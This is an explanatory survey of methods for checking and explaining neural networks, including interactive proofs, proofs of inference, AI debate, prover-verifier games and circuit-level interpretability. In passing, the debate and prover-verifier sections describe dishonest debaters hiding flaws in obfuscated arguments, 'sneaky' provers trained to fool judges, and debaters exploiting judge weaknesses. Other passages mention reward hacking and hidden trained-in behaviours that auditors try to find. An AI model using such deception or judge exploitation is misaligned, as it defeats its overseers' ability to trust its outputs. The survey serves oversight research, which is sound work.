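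In August 2026 Christiano gave ARC about a 10 percent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes the work of ARC's researchers obsolete. Those goals are to find explanations of trained networks automatically and efficiently, to extend them to models trained on real-world data, and to use them to answer questions that sampling can't.

He divides the plan into two bets. The first is that everything a computer program does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the behaviour, and he gives this less than even odds. His main reason for hope is that mathematicians have found thousands of surprising patterns by hand and have reliably explained them the same way.

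The AlgZoo results so far are evidence against the second bet. Training a network with 432 weights takes very little computation, yet several researchers have failed to explain one. This evidence is limited because the researchers worked largely by hand, while the bet is about what an automated search could do. Christiano thinks if ARC's approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

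## Checking long arguments with random questions

A certificate checker has to read every line of the certificate, and an estimator has to read the whole explanation. A checker that can ask random questions about one particular computation can read much less and still confirm that the computation is correct, with a small, known chance of error. Sampling also uses randomness, but to choose inputs for the network.

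### A random test for matrix products

Most of the arithmetic in a neural network is matrix multiplication. Suppose a powerful but untrusted machine outputs C as the product of two n × n matrices, A and B. Recomputing the product in the ordinary way takes n³ multiplications. Rūsiņš Freivalds found a much faster check in the 1970s. The checker picks a random vector r of 0s and 1s, computes Br, multiplies the result by A, and compares the answer with Cr. This takes about 3n² multiplications. For n = 1,024, that is about 3 million instead of 1.1 billion.

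For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the machine's answer C has 51 instead of 50. With r = (1, 1), A(Br) is (41, 93) and Cr is (41, 94), so the test catches the error. With r = (1, 0), both are (19, 43), so the test misses it.

A false product passes at most half the time. If AB and C differ, some entry of AB − C isn't zero. If every other entry of r stays fixed, switching the one that multiplies this entry from 0 to 1 changes a number in (AB − C)r, so that number can't be zero for both values. The chance that a false product passes 20 independent rounds is at most 1 in 2^20, less than one in a million.

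Recomputing 20 random entries of C would be a far weaker test. If one of the million or so entries is wrong, those 20 will miss it 99.998 percent of the time. Freivalds' test does better because each number in Cr combines a whole row of C, so a single wrong entry shows up half the time.

### The sum-check protocol

Freivalds' test needs nothing more from the machine once it has reported C. In an interactive proof, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985, a weak checker keeps questioning a powerful prover. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) compares an ordinary written proof to a book, which can't answer a reader's questions. In an interactive proof, an honest prover must be able to convince the checker of every true claim (completeness), and no prover may convince it of a false claim except with small probability (soundness).

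The sum-check protocol is an interactive proof that a polynomial adds up to a stated total over all 0/1 inputs. Take a circuit that computes "x or (y and z)", which outputs 1 for five of its eight inputs. The polynomial

g(x, y, z) = x + yz − xyz

gives the same outputs, but one can also evaluate it at numbers other than 0 and 1. The prover claims that g adds up to 5 over the eight inputs.

1. The prover adds up g over y and z, leaving x open, and sends the result, 3x + 1. Its values at x = 0 and x = 1 are 1 and 4, which add up to 5 as claimed. The checker picks a random x, say 10, where the line gives 31.
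2. The prover now has to show that g(10, y, z) adds up to 31. It sends 20 − 9y, whose values at 0 and 1 are 20 and 11. The checker picks y = 2, where this line gives 2.
3. The prover sends 10 − 18z, whose values at 0 and 1 are 10 and −8, which add up to 2. The checker picks z = 5, where this line gives −80.
4. The checker computes g(10, 2, 5) for itself. The answer is 10 + 10 − 100 = −80, so it accepts.

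Suppose the prover claims a total of 6 instead. It can't send 3x + 1, because the values at 0 and 1 add up to 5. It could send 4x + 1, whose values there are 1 and 5. But two different lines meet at no more than one point, in this case x = 0. Unless the checker picks that point, the prover has to defend another false claim in the next round, and the checker tests the last claim by evaluating g itself. If the checker picks from 101 numbers each time, it accepts the false total with probability at most 3/101. Real systems use arithmetic modulo a prime and pick from far more numbers.

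With n variables, sum-check requires the checker to do n short rounds and one evaluation of g, whereas adding up the outputs directly takes 2^n evaluations. A network's accuracy can be written as a sum of this kind by translating the network into a suitable polynomial, which takes extra variables. In principle, a weak computer could therefore confirm the exact accuracy of a network with 100-bit inputs, but with no further structure to exploit, the prover would still have to add up 2^100 terms.

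In 1992 Adi Shamir published a proof that every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory has an interactive proof. One such problem is whether a ReLU network ever violates its specification. Short certificates probably don't exist for every safe network, but interactive proofs still work because the checker accepts a small chance of error and the prover can't foresee the questions. As far as anyone knows, though, the prover may need exponential time. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) describes a machine-checked proof of sum-check.

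### Proofs that need only a few random readings

The PCP theorem ("PCP" stands for probabilistically checkable proof) gives a similar result without a conversation. Any proof that a computer can check in polynomial time can be rewritten so that a checker needs to read only three bits, chosen at random. Each reading has at least a fixed chance of exposing a false claim, so repeated readings can make the risk of accepting one as small as the checker wants. The rewritten proof consists of the values of polynomials at many points. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at few points, so a single mistake in the original changes most of the rewritten version.

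The best known rewritings make a proof of n symbols longer by a factor that is a power of log n. The prover also has to find the complete proof and process all of it. For the proof about Pythagorean triples, the prover would have to process all 200 terabytes so that the reader doesn't have to. The original proof must also be formal already, because only symbols can be converted into polynomials.

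The prover must also be unable to change the text after seeing which bits the checker requests. It can commit to the text by hashing it in blocks, then hashing pairs of hashes until one short string remains. Changing a block later would change this string, unless the prover can break the hash function. *State of the Art Report* (2023), a survey of verified computation, calls such systems "arguments" because they are sound only against provers with limited computing power.

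### Proofs that a network produced an output

A company that runs a language model for customers could secretly use a smaller one, because the customers see only the text. A proof of inference shows that a model with particular weights computes that text from the prompt. The company first publishes a commitment to its weights, then attaches a proof to each answer.

The proof must be about an exact function, and rounding makes ordinary floating-point arithmetic unsuitable. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) therefore replaces the model with an integer-only version and proves the whole run with sum-check and hash commitments. For Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, proving a run on one graphics processor takes 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens and 398 seconds for 16,384 tokens. A proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the run itself. The chance of accepting a false claim is about 2^−103, assuming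 the hash function behaves like a random one.

These systems have improved quickly. The table's timings for the two older systems come from *DiFR* (2025). One of those systems, *ZKTorch* (2025), is a general compiler that handles 61 kinds of layer. Solberg reports the figures for FlashProve, a system from Anthropic. The times aren't directly comparable because the systems ran on different hardware and prove different things.

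| System | Network | Weights | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2 | 13 billion | 803 s per run, plus 986 s for the commitment |
| ZKTorch (2025) | Llama 2 | 7 billion | about 2,646 s per token |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5 | 32 billion | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick | 400.7 billion | about 111 tokens per second |

Llama 4 Maverick uses only about 16 billion of its weights for any one token, so its output is easier to prove than its size suggests. FlashProve works on stretches of 1,024 tokens, and by default each proof checks only that the next token is the model's highest-ranked token. Sable checks every token of a reply, including the random sampling. But FlashProve keeps the weights secret, whereas Solberg estimates that about 20,000 Sable proofs would reveal them.

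Unlike the solvers and compact proofs, this approach scales well with network size. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measured proving times for three sizes of GPT-2 on the same kind of setup, with 16 tokens of text. The smallest took 104 seconds and the largest, with about six times as many weights, took 526.

Two methods need less computation because they check only part of the run. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves only randomly chosen layers, and has been run once on a Llama 2 model with 70 billion weights. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) commits to all the activations and then opens a path of neurons through the network. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds on a model with 7 billion weights, while zkLLM takes 388 seconds to produce a proof for the same model. Neither method spreads a mistake through the whole record as a PCP does, so if someone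 alters one layer out of 80, a check of eight random layers will miss it nine times out of ten.

Proofs of inference show what a network computed but not why. If a model deceives its users, the proof for a deceptive answer is as valid as the proof for an honest one. The proof also covers the integer version of the model, and Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B differs from the original on the most likely next token 13.7 percent of the time.

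The same cryptography could still help with explanations, because the program in a compact proof is also a computation on the weights. A company could in principle prove that the program returned an accuracy bound of 95 percent for its secret weights, and outsiders could check this without running the program. But someone would first have to understand the network well enough to write the program.

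### Models that prove their answers

For some tasks, a model can prove that its answer is right, so the user doesn't need an explanation of the network. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, trained small transformers to do this for greatest common divisors. The greatest common divisor of 30 and 42 is 6, and the numbers 3 and −2 prove it, because

3 × 30 − 2 × 42 = 6.

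Any number that divides both 30 and 42 must also divide the left side of the equation, and so must divide 6. The checker only has to confirm that the equation holds and that 6 divides both numbers, so it never accepts a wrong answer, whatever model produced it.

The transformers had 6.3 million weights and worked with numbers up to 10,000. Amit and colleagues tested them on 1,000 new pairs.

| Training | Correct answers | Answers with a valid proof |
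|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none attempted |
| Imitating valid proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then rewards for accepted proofs | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Imitating proofs with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

Users can learn little from average accuracy about whether a particular answer is right, whereas an accepted proof establishes that it is. With the second method, however, the model can't prove many of its correct answers, and a cautious user would have to discard them. The intermediate steps in the last method come from Euclid's algorithm, but the model wasn't merely copying the steps in its training examples, because it also learned to prove answers that take more steps than those examples showed.

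Someone had to design this checker for one task, and each new task needs its own. An accepted proof also doesn't show how the network found the answer. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) studies checkers that are themselves trained networks. It notes that the compact proofs of Gross and colleagues give stronger guarantees, because they use the weights, but don't yet scale to the problems and models it considers.

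### Debate

All the methods so far need a claim precise enough to turn into arithmetic, and nobody can turn "this contract protects the tenant" into arithmetic. Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, needs only an argument that breaks into steps a judge can assess. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and each tries to narrow the dispute to a point where the other is wrong.

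Suppose one system writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. The second system reports that a function returns the wrong value. The first traces through the function, and the second disputes one line, which calls a library. In the end they disagree only about which version of the library is installed. A person can look that up without understanding the rest of the program.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that two theorems about single provers, Shamir's theorem and the PCP theorem, fail when a computation may consult a black box, such as a person's judgement. In sum-check, the checker needed the value of g at x = 10, but a person can only judge whether x is true or false. A second prover with an incentive to find mistakes replaces this algebraic check.

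In doubly-efficient debate, the honest side needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the judge needs far less time than either side. Suppose an argument has 1,024 steps, and the two sides agree on the start but not on the result. They compare their intermediate results after step 512. If these match, the mistake is in the second half, and otherwise it is in the first. Ten such comparisons, each halving the disputed part, leave a single step for a person to judge.

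Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the number of human judgements needed can stay constant however long the argument is. A version of the result allows for some randomness in the judgements, and its proof has been formalised in Lean. But the debaters must be able to write out the whole argument in steps that careful people could judge, and to predict how those people would judge each step.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two AI systems of equal ability, one of which tells the truth. They show that one prover is enough if the conclusion stays the same when a small fraction ε of the human judgements change. In their most efficient protocol, the number of judgements needed grows like 1/ε, so ε = 1 percent would require on the order of 100. They cite a proof that no such method works for every computation. If a conclusion depends on every judgement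 being right, the checker has to look at all of them. Contracts can depend on every detail in this way, and a misplaced comma has cost some companies millions of dollars.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Recursive debate lets the debaters expand only the disputed parts of an argument. However, a dishonest debater can make an argument that both sides know is flawed, even though neither can find the flaw. Beth Barnes described this serious weakness, the problem of obfuscated arguments, in 2020.

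Let x be the product of two secret primes with hundreds of digits each. The dishonest debater claims that x is prime, divides the numbers between 1 and x into ten ranges, and says of each range that it contains no factor of x. A standard test quickly shows that x isn't prime, so both debaters know that at least one of these statements is false. But identifying a false one would help to factor x, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that. The honest debater can only guess, and has to guess again when the dishonest debater divides the chosen range into ten smaller ones.

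Doubly-efficient debate avoids this by making the debaters write out the full argument, which gives up much of the saving. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw. The prover divides its claim into subclaims, and its opponent, the estimator, estimates the probability that each one is true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. The next round is about that subclaim, and a human judgement settles the last round. Apart from a starting reward for agreeing with the estimator's first guess, the prover gains only by correctly pointing out errors in the estimates.

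In the example with ten ranges, the estimator can give each "no factor here" a probability of 90 percent. The prover can't tell which statement is false, so it will probably pick a true one, where the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If it then divides that range into ten smaller ones, the next error is about 1 point. The dishonest prover therefore gets very little reward.

The protocol can reject true claims if the argument for them is too sensitive to errors in its subclaims. The protocol requires an argument to be ρ-stable, which means that if each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. Suppose two-thirds of the studies on a drug support it, and the conclusion follows the majority. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to change the conclusion, so ρ is 4. If the conclusion instead depends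 on ten subclaims all being true, ρ is 10.

With d levels of subclaims, the two guarantees are:

- An honest prover that can answer every subclaim and has a stable argument earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever the estimator does.
- Against any prover, some estimator can hold its average reward to at most (the share of questions it answers correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η. This holds even if the prover's arguments are unstable or obfuscated.

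A high average reward against a good enough estimator therefore shows that the prover answers most questions correctly. The estimator can need more computation than the prover, by a factor that grows like 2^(3q)/η², where q is the number of subclaims at each step. The second guarantee is meaningful only if η is smaller than 1/ρ^(d+1). With ρ = 4, 1/η² then grows at least like 16^d, while the full argument has about q^d steps. The proved upper limit on the estimator's computation can therefore be lower than the computation for the full argument only if q is above 16, and for q = 17 the factor 2^(3q) is already more than 10^15. A trained estimator might need much less computation than this limit.

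The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper was wrong because it relied on a faulty definition of stability. Three of the paper's authors found the error and corrected it in the revised version of July 2026.

### Training models to write checkable solutions

A correct argument is of little use to a judge who can't follow it. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) first trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school maths problems, rewarding it only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

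Kirchner and colleagues then trained the model, called the prover, together with a much smaller model that scores how convincing a solution is. The prover earns rewards for solutions that score highly, which must be correct when it plays the helpful role and wrong when it plays the sneaky role. The small model then trains on solutions from both roles, and the cycle repeats.

Over several rounds, the small model became harder to fool. The helpful solutions became more accurate, and by the end people could judge them about as well as the original model's solutions. But the prover was less accurate than the one trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. The sneaky solutions also became harder for people to catch, although the researchers warn that this part of the study may be flawed.

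The method worked when the small model had about a thousandth of the prover's training compute. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable. With equal compute, the small model stopped getting harder to fool, perhaps because the prover could predict the small model's mistakes. The method also needs problems with known answers, and a solution that people can check may have little to do with how the network reached its answer.

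### Experiments with human and model judges

In some experiments, people make better decisions after a debate, though the gains are modest. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, collected 507 human judgements on unfamiliar scientific topics. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement, then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief. Accuracy rose from 41.3 percent before the debate to 57.6 percent after it. When judges instead questioned a single AI system that argued for one answer, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, which could easily be chance.

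Even after a debate, the judges did only slightly better than a coin flip. The data don't support Carro and colleagues' claim that the benefit carries over to related questions (p = 1.0). Weighted voting by several judges did better, raising accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent.

Results with AI models as judges are mixed. In one of Carro and colleagues' settings, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though that drop may be chance. In an earlier experiment on claims about COVID-19, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate improved people's accuracy by 6.9 percent. Models that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were more accurate judges than people were, at 78.5 percent compared with 70.1 percent.

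*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate helps a model judge. One model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. The critic helped in three of five pairings, mostly because judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. In those three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge checked the critic's points instead of just summarising them, but five pairings are too few to show that this pattern holds generally.

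In these tests, a single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. The theory of debate relies on repeatedly narrowing the dispute, so the tests give it little support. But the judges could see the whole solution, and debate is meant for arguments too long for a judge to read in full.

Carro and colleagues also describe two 2026 studies that used debate to train models. In one, debate reduced reward hacking, where a model gets a high score without doing the intended task. In the other, the debaters became better at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that classical interactive proofs assume the checker carries out every check exactly, which people don't do, so such problems are to be expected.

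None of these debates was about how a network works. Debaters could argue about an explanation of a network if it consisted of claims that a judge can assess one at a time, such as "this attention head copies the largest number". For large language models, the explanations in this form are short descriptions of single parts, and someone has to find out how much of the model's behaviour they capture.

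## Testing compressed explanations of large language models by experiment

None of the proofs or estimates described so far can explain what a large language model does. Researchers usually shorten the explanation first by leaving out most of the network, then run the model on sample inputs to measure how much the short version misses.

### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a general way to test an explanation by experiment. A researcher diagrams the network's computation and the simpler algorithm that is supposed to explain it, then matches each part of the algorithm to a part of the network. The researcher then swaps activations between inputs wherever the explanation implies that a swap shouldn't matter, and measures how well the network still performs.

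Suppose a network receives three numbers and outputs whether either of the first two is above 3. The explanation is that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines the results, and part C is irrelevant. When the network runs on (5, 6, 7), the test can replace A's activation with its value on (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both above 3. It can replace C's activation with its value on any input. The test makes all such replacements at once and repeats them at every step back to the input, so one run can mix many inputs, up to 51 for one explanation that Redwood tested.

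An explanation scores 100 percent if the network does as well as it did without swaps, and 0 percent if it does as badly as it would with shuffled labels. Redwood tried this on a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance. The explanation scored 84 or 88 percent in versions that specified only some of the details, and 72 percent in the version that specified them all. Another test concerned induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. A simple description of these heads in a two-layer model scored only 35 percent. Several additions to the description, such as letting the heads match three tokens in a row instead of one, raised the score to 86 percent.

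Redwood swaps in activations from other inputs because setting activations to zero or to an average can put the network in a state that no real input produces. A swapped activation has a normal value but carries no information about the current input. The test is milder than the worst-case ablation in the Max-of-4 proofs, so passing it doesn't establish a bound.

A wrong explanation can also pass the test. For example, one part of a network may apply a rule of thumb while another part suppresses it where it would mislead. On examples where the rule works, the suppressing part only hurts performance, so an explanation that ignores it can seem complete. The test also can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data. Redwood proposed letting an adversary add detail to an explanation in whatever way changes the score most.

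Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers, later wrote in a post that he thought nobody had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a network that wasn't a toy. The low scores helped persuade the team to stop working on interpretability a few months later. Explanations of tiny networks have done better. A commenter on the post reports that the published explanation of how a network does modular addition held up quite well.

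### Scoring circuits on a common scale

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark uses similar swaps to compare methods for finding circuits. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report the results of a competition based on it. Each input comes with a counterfactual, a similar input with a different right answer. Everything outside the circuit takes the activations it would have on the counterfactual. If m measures how strongly the right answer beats the counterfactual's answer, then

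faithfulness = (m for the circuit − m for an empty circuit) / (m for the whole model − m for an empty circuit).

A circuit with a faithfulness of 1 prefers the right answer exactly as strongly as the whole model does. The benchmark measures nine circuits per method, containing from 0.1 to 50 percent of the model's components, and plots faithfulness against size. The score is the area between this curve and 1, so lower is better. These are the scores for Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion weights:

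| Task | Random circuits | Attribution patching | Attribution patching with integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working out who received a gift | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Addition and subtraction | 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Multiple-choice questions about colours | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Easy school science questions | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Harder school science questions | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.22 |

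Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate how much each connection matters, which is much faster than removing connections one at a time. The version with integrated gradients averages several of these estimates. Both methods do well on the simple tasks and worse on the science questions. A method can score well without finding a small circuit that matches the model, because small circuit sizes make up little of the area that determines the score. For example, a method whose circuits failed completely below 5 percent of the model's size and matched the model perfectly above that would still score about 0.05.

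A separate score rises the more strongly a circuit favors the right answer, regardless of how strongly the whole model favors it. On the gift task, one method scored 3.20 with Gemma 2, so its circuits favored the right answer about three times as strongly as the whole model did. A circuit can do this by leaving out parts of the model that work against the right answer, which is the problem Redwood described.

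### Attribution graphs

Many circuits consist of whole attention heads and layers, each of which may have many functions. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe a finer method, developed at Anthropic, in which they train a replacement for a model's MLP layers made of features that are easier to interpret than neurons. Each feature reads from one layer and can write to every later one. The replacements had between 300,000 and 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Only about a hundred features are active at each token, so an explanation of a single prompt can be much shorter than a description of the whole replacement.

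The largest replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50 percent of test prompts, which were limited to those where the original was right but less than 80 percent confident. To study one prompt, the researchers add error nodes, which supply whatever the features failed to reproduce, and fix the attention weights at the values the original model used. These corrections guarantee that the replacement gives exactly the original's output on that prompt, so the match isn't evidence that the features are right. Nothing in the graph leads into an error node, so what these nodes contribute remains unexplained.

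An attribution graph has a node for each active feature, input token, error and likely output. The edge from one feature to another has the strength

activation of the first feature × weight of the connection between them.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Pruning keeps the nodes and edges that most affect the output. It typically removes nine in ten nodes and reduces the share of behaviour explained by 20 percent. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so researchers group related features by hand until they have a diagram with a few boxes.

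When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, for example, one path in the graph computes the last digit, 5, from 6 and 9, and another estimates that the sum is about 92. Together they give 95. To test this, the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, and the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 for the last digit. But when they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, it answered 91, although 6 and 6 would give a last digit of 2. The model evidently does have both paths, but the graph leaves out something that affects the answer.

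In a companion paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team reported that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. One major gap is that the graphs show which information attention moved between tokens, but not why the model attended to those tokens. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) credits later work with progress on this, but notes that the attention circuits that work finds are usually not simple.

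Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) let anyone produce such graphs for popular open models. The replacement may be unnecessary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's own MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features, and traced circuits through the neurons directly.

### Labels written by AI systems

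No team of people could label 30 million features, so researchers have AI systems do it. In 2023, a project at OpenAI had a language model describe what made each neuron fire, then scored the description by how well a model could use it to predict the neuron's activations. Nick Cammarata, who started the project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, recalls in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that only about 1.7 percent of neurons counted as interpretable by the project's most generous measure.

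Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to the essay, had AI agents run experiments on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and write the descriptions. They then gave each description to another model and tested it in three ways:

- **Detection:** the model predicts whether the neuron fires in a passage. It was right 95 percent of the time when the alternative was random text.
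- **Simulation:** the model predicts how strongly the neuron fires at each token, and the predictions replace the real activations. For strong activations, this repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off.
- **Synthesis:** the model writes text to make the neuron fire. This text produced stronger activations than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The detection test is fairly easy to pass. The label "Colorado" would score well against random text even if the neuron also fired for Utah, because few random passages mention either state. Simulation is a better test because it measures whether the label captures the information the rest of the network uses from the neuron.

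A label may also describe when a neuron fires but not what it does. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives the example of a neuron in Llama 3.1 that makes the model more likely to write "John", whether the answer is the password-cracking program John the Ripper or the John for whom a Gospel is named. The neuron's automated label doesn't mention the name. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automated labels for their features, but generally found human labels more reliable.

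### Training models to have short explanations

Developers could instead train a model that is simpler to explain. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each table to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks with every unit outside the circuit fixed at its average value. Removing a circuit's few nodes severely damages the model's performance on that task. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicts text equally well. The circuit that closes a string with the right quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head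 uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far and outputs two if the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. If this explanation is right, a very long list should dilute the average and make the model omit the second bracket. The researchers tested this, and the full model failed as predicted, as did ordinary models of similar ability. This is better evidence than a high score on the original task, because the explanation predicted a failure on inputs unlike those used to find it.

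Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they don't expect such models ever to match the best ordinary ones. They closely studied three circuits, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's time. They also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. Changing the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model then made the ordinary model much more likely to choose the other mark.

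A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial share of the non-zero weights can be explained one at a time, which isn't true of ordinary models.

### Whether ordinary neurons are already readable

Cammarata argues that ordinary networks don't need such treatment. The usual view is that a network has more concepts than neurons, so it packs unrelated concepts into the same neuron. The standard example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats and cars. Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review.

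Each neuron in Qwen3-32B has two "poles", the positive and negative sides of its activation. He estimates that about 90 percent of poles have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. He calls these audits preliminary and warns that the numbers depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations one includes.

Evidence from Anthropic supports the same conclusion. Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to a model's output, not only what makes them fire. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled. Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represent related concepts.

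A full explanation can be long even if every neuron is readable. The 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 has about 459,000 MLP neurons, so describing each in ten words would take 4.6 million words, and that wouldn't cover attention or how the neurons work together. An explanation of one output could be much shorter if only a few neurons mattered. When Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in the parts of Qwen3.6 that the model selects for each token, its prediction loss rose by only 2.9 percent.

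But larger models may need longer explanations. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need at each token to keep the rise in their loss to that same 2.9 percent. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

According to *Media Monitor*, Christopher Potts of Stanford told MIT Technology Review that Cammarata's essay is little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton and Cammarata could both be right, since researchers could know what most neurons respond to and still understand little about why a model behaves as it does.

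### What sampled tests can miss

One bad result can refute an explanation, but good results support it only for inputs like those in the sample. An explanation that holds on all 10,000 randomly sampled prompts could still fail on about 3 in every 10,000, which would be 300,000 failures a day for a model that answers a billion prompts a day. Average scores are even less sensitive to rare failures. Omitting a mechanism that is active on one prompt in a million barely lowers an explanation's score, even if that mechanism is the one that matters for safety. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) makes a related objection to Goodfire's results. People wanted interpretability to explain and anticipate unexpected behaviour, so it matters which prompts researchers test.

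Pruning adds to this problem because it keeps whatever has the largest effect on the prompts studied. The explanation therefore leaves out any trigger that none of those prompts contains. In small image networks, where a solver could check the circuits found by sampling, fewer than half matched the network throughout small regions around the test images.

Several explanations can also pass the same test. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an experiment may show that a part of a model matters without showing what it does. When researchers switch off an attention head, later parts sometimes compensate, by an amount that varies between inputs, so a small effect doesn't prove the head was unimportant. The results of swapping activations can depend on how researchers choose the replacement and measure the effect. Features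 are uncertain too, because sparse autoencoders trained separately on the same model may find different ones.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical theory of when a simple algorithm is a faithful simplification of a network. The theory makes a claim of faithfulness exact, but checking whether the claim holds for a particular large model currently requires sampling.

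### Using incomplete explanations

For some purposes, an explanation doesn't have to be complete. Shlegeris suggests judging work on models' internals by its performance on practical tasks instead of its faithfulness. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report some results of this kind in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Neurons chosen for what they respond to and what they add to the output generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using these neurons to change a model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods. The neurons also helped to show that most of the "unlearning" methods tested, which are meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, seem only to hide it.

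Other interpretability tools have done worse on practical tests. *Methodological disaster zone*, a commentary on Stanford's website, cites a result that sparse autoencoders do worse than even simple methods on AxBench, a benchmark that tests how well methods detect concepts in a model and steer its behaviour. It also mentions the criticism that advanced interpretability methods are often no better than simple data analysis.

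Auditing is probably the strongest practical case for compressed explanations. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons help an auditor discover hidden behaviours trained into a model. An incomplete or partly wrong explanation can still lead the auditor to the right prompt, and running the model on that prompt confirms the behaviour. But if the auditor finds nothing, the model may be safe or the explanation may have missed a hidden behaviour.
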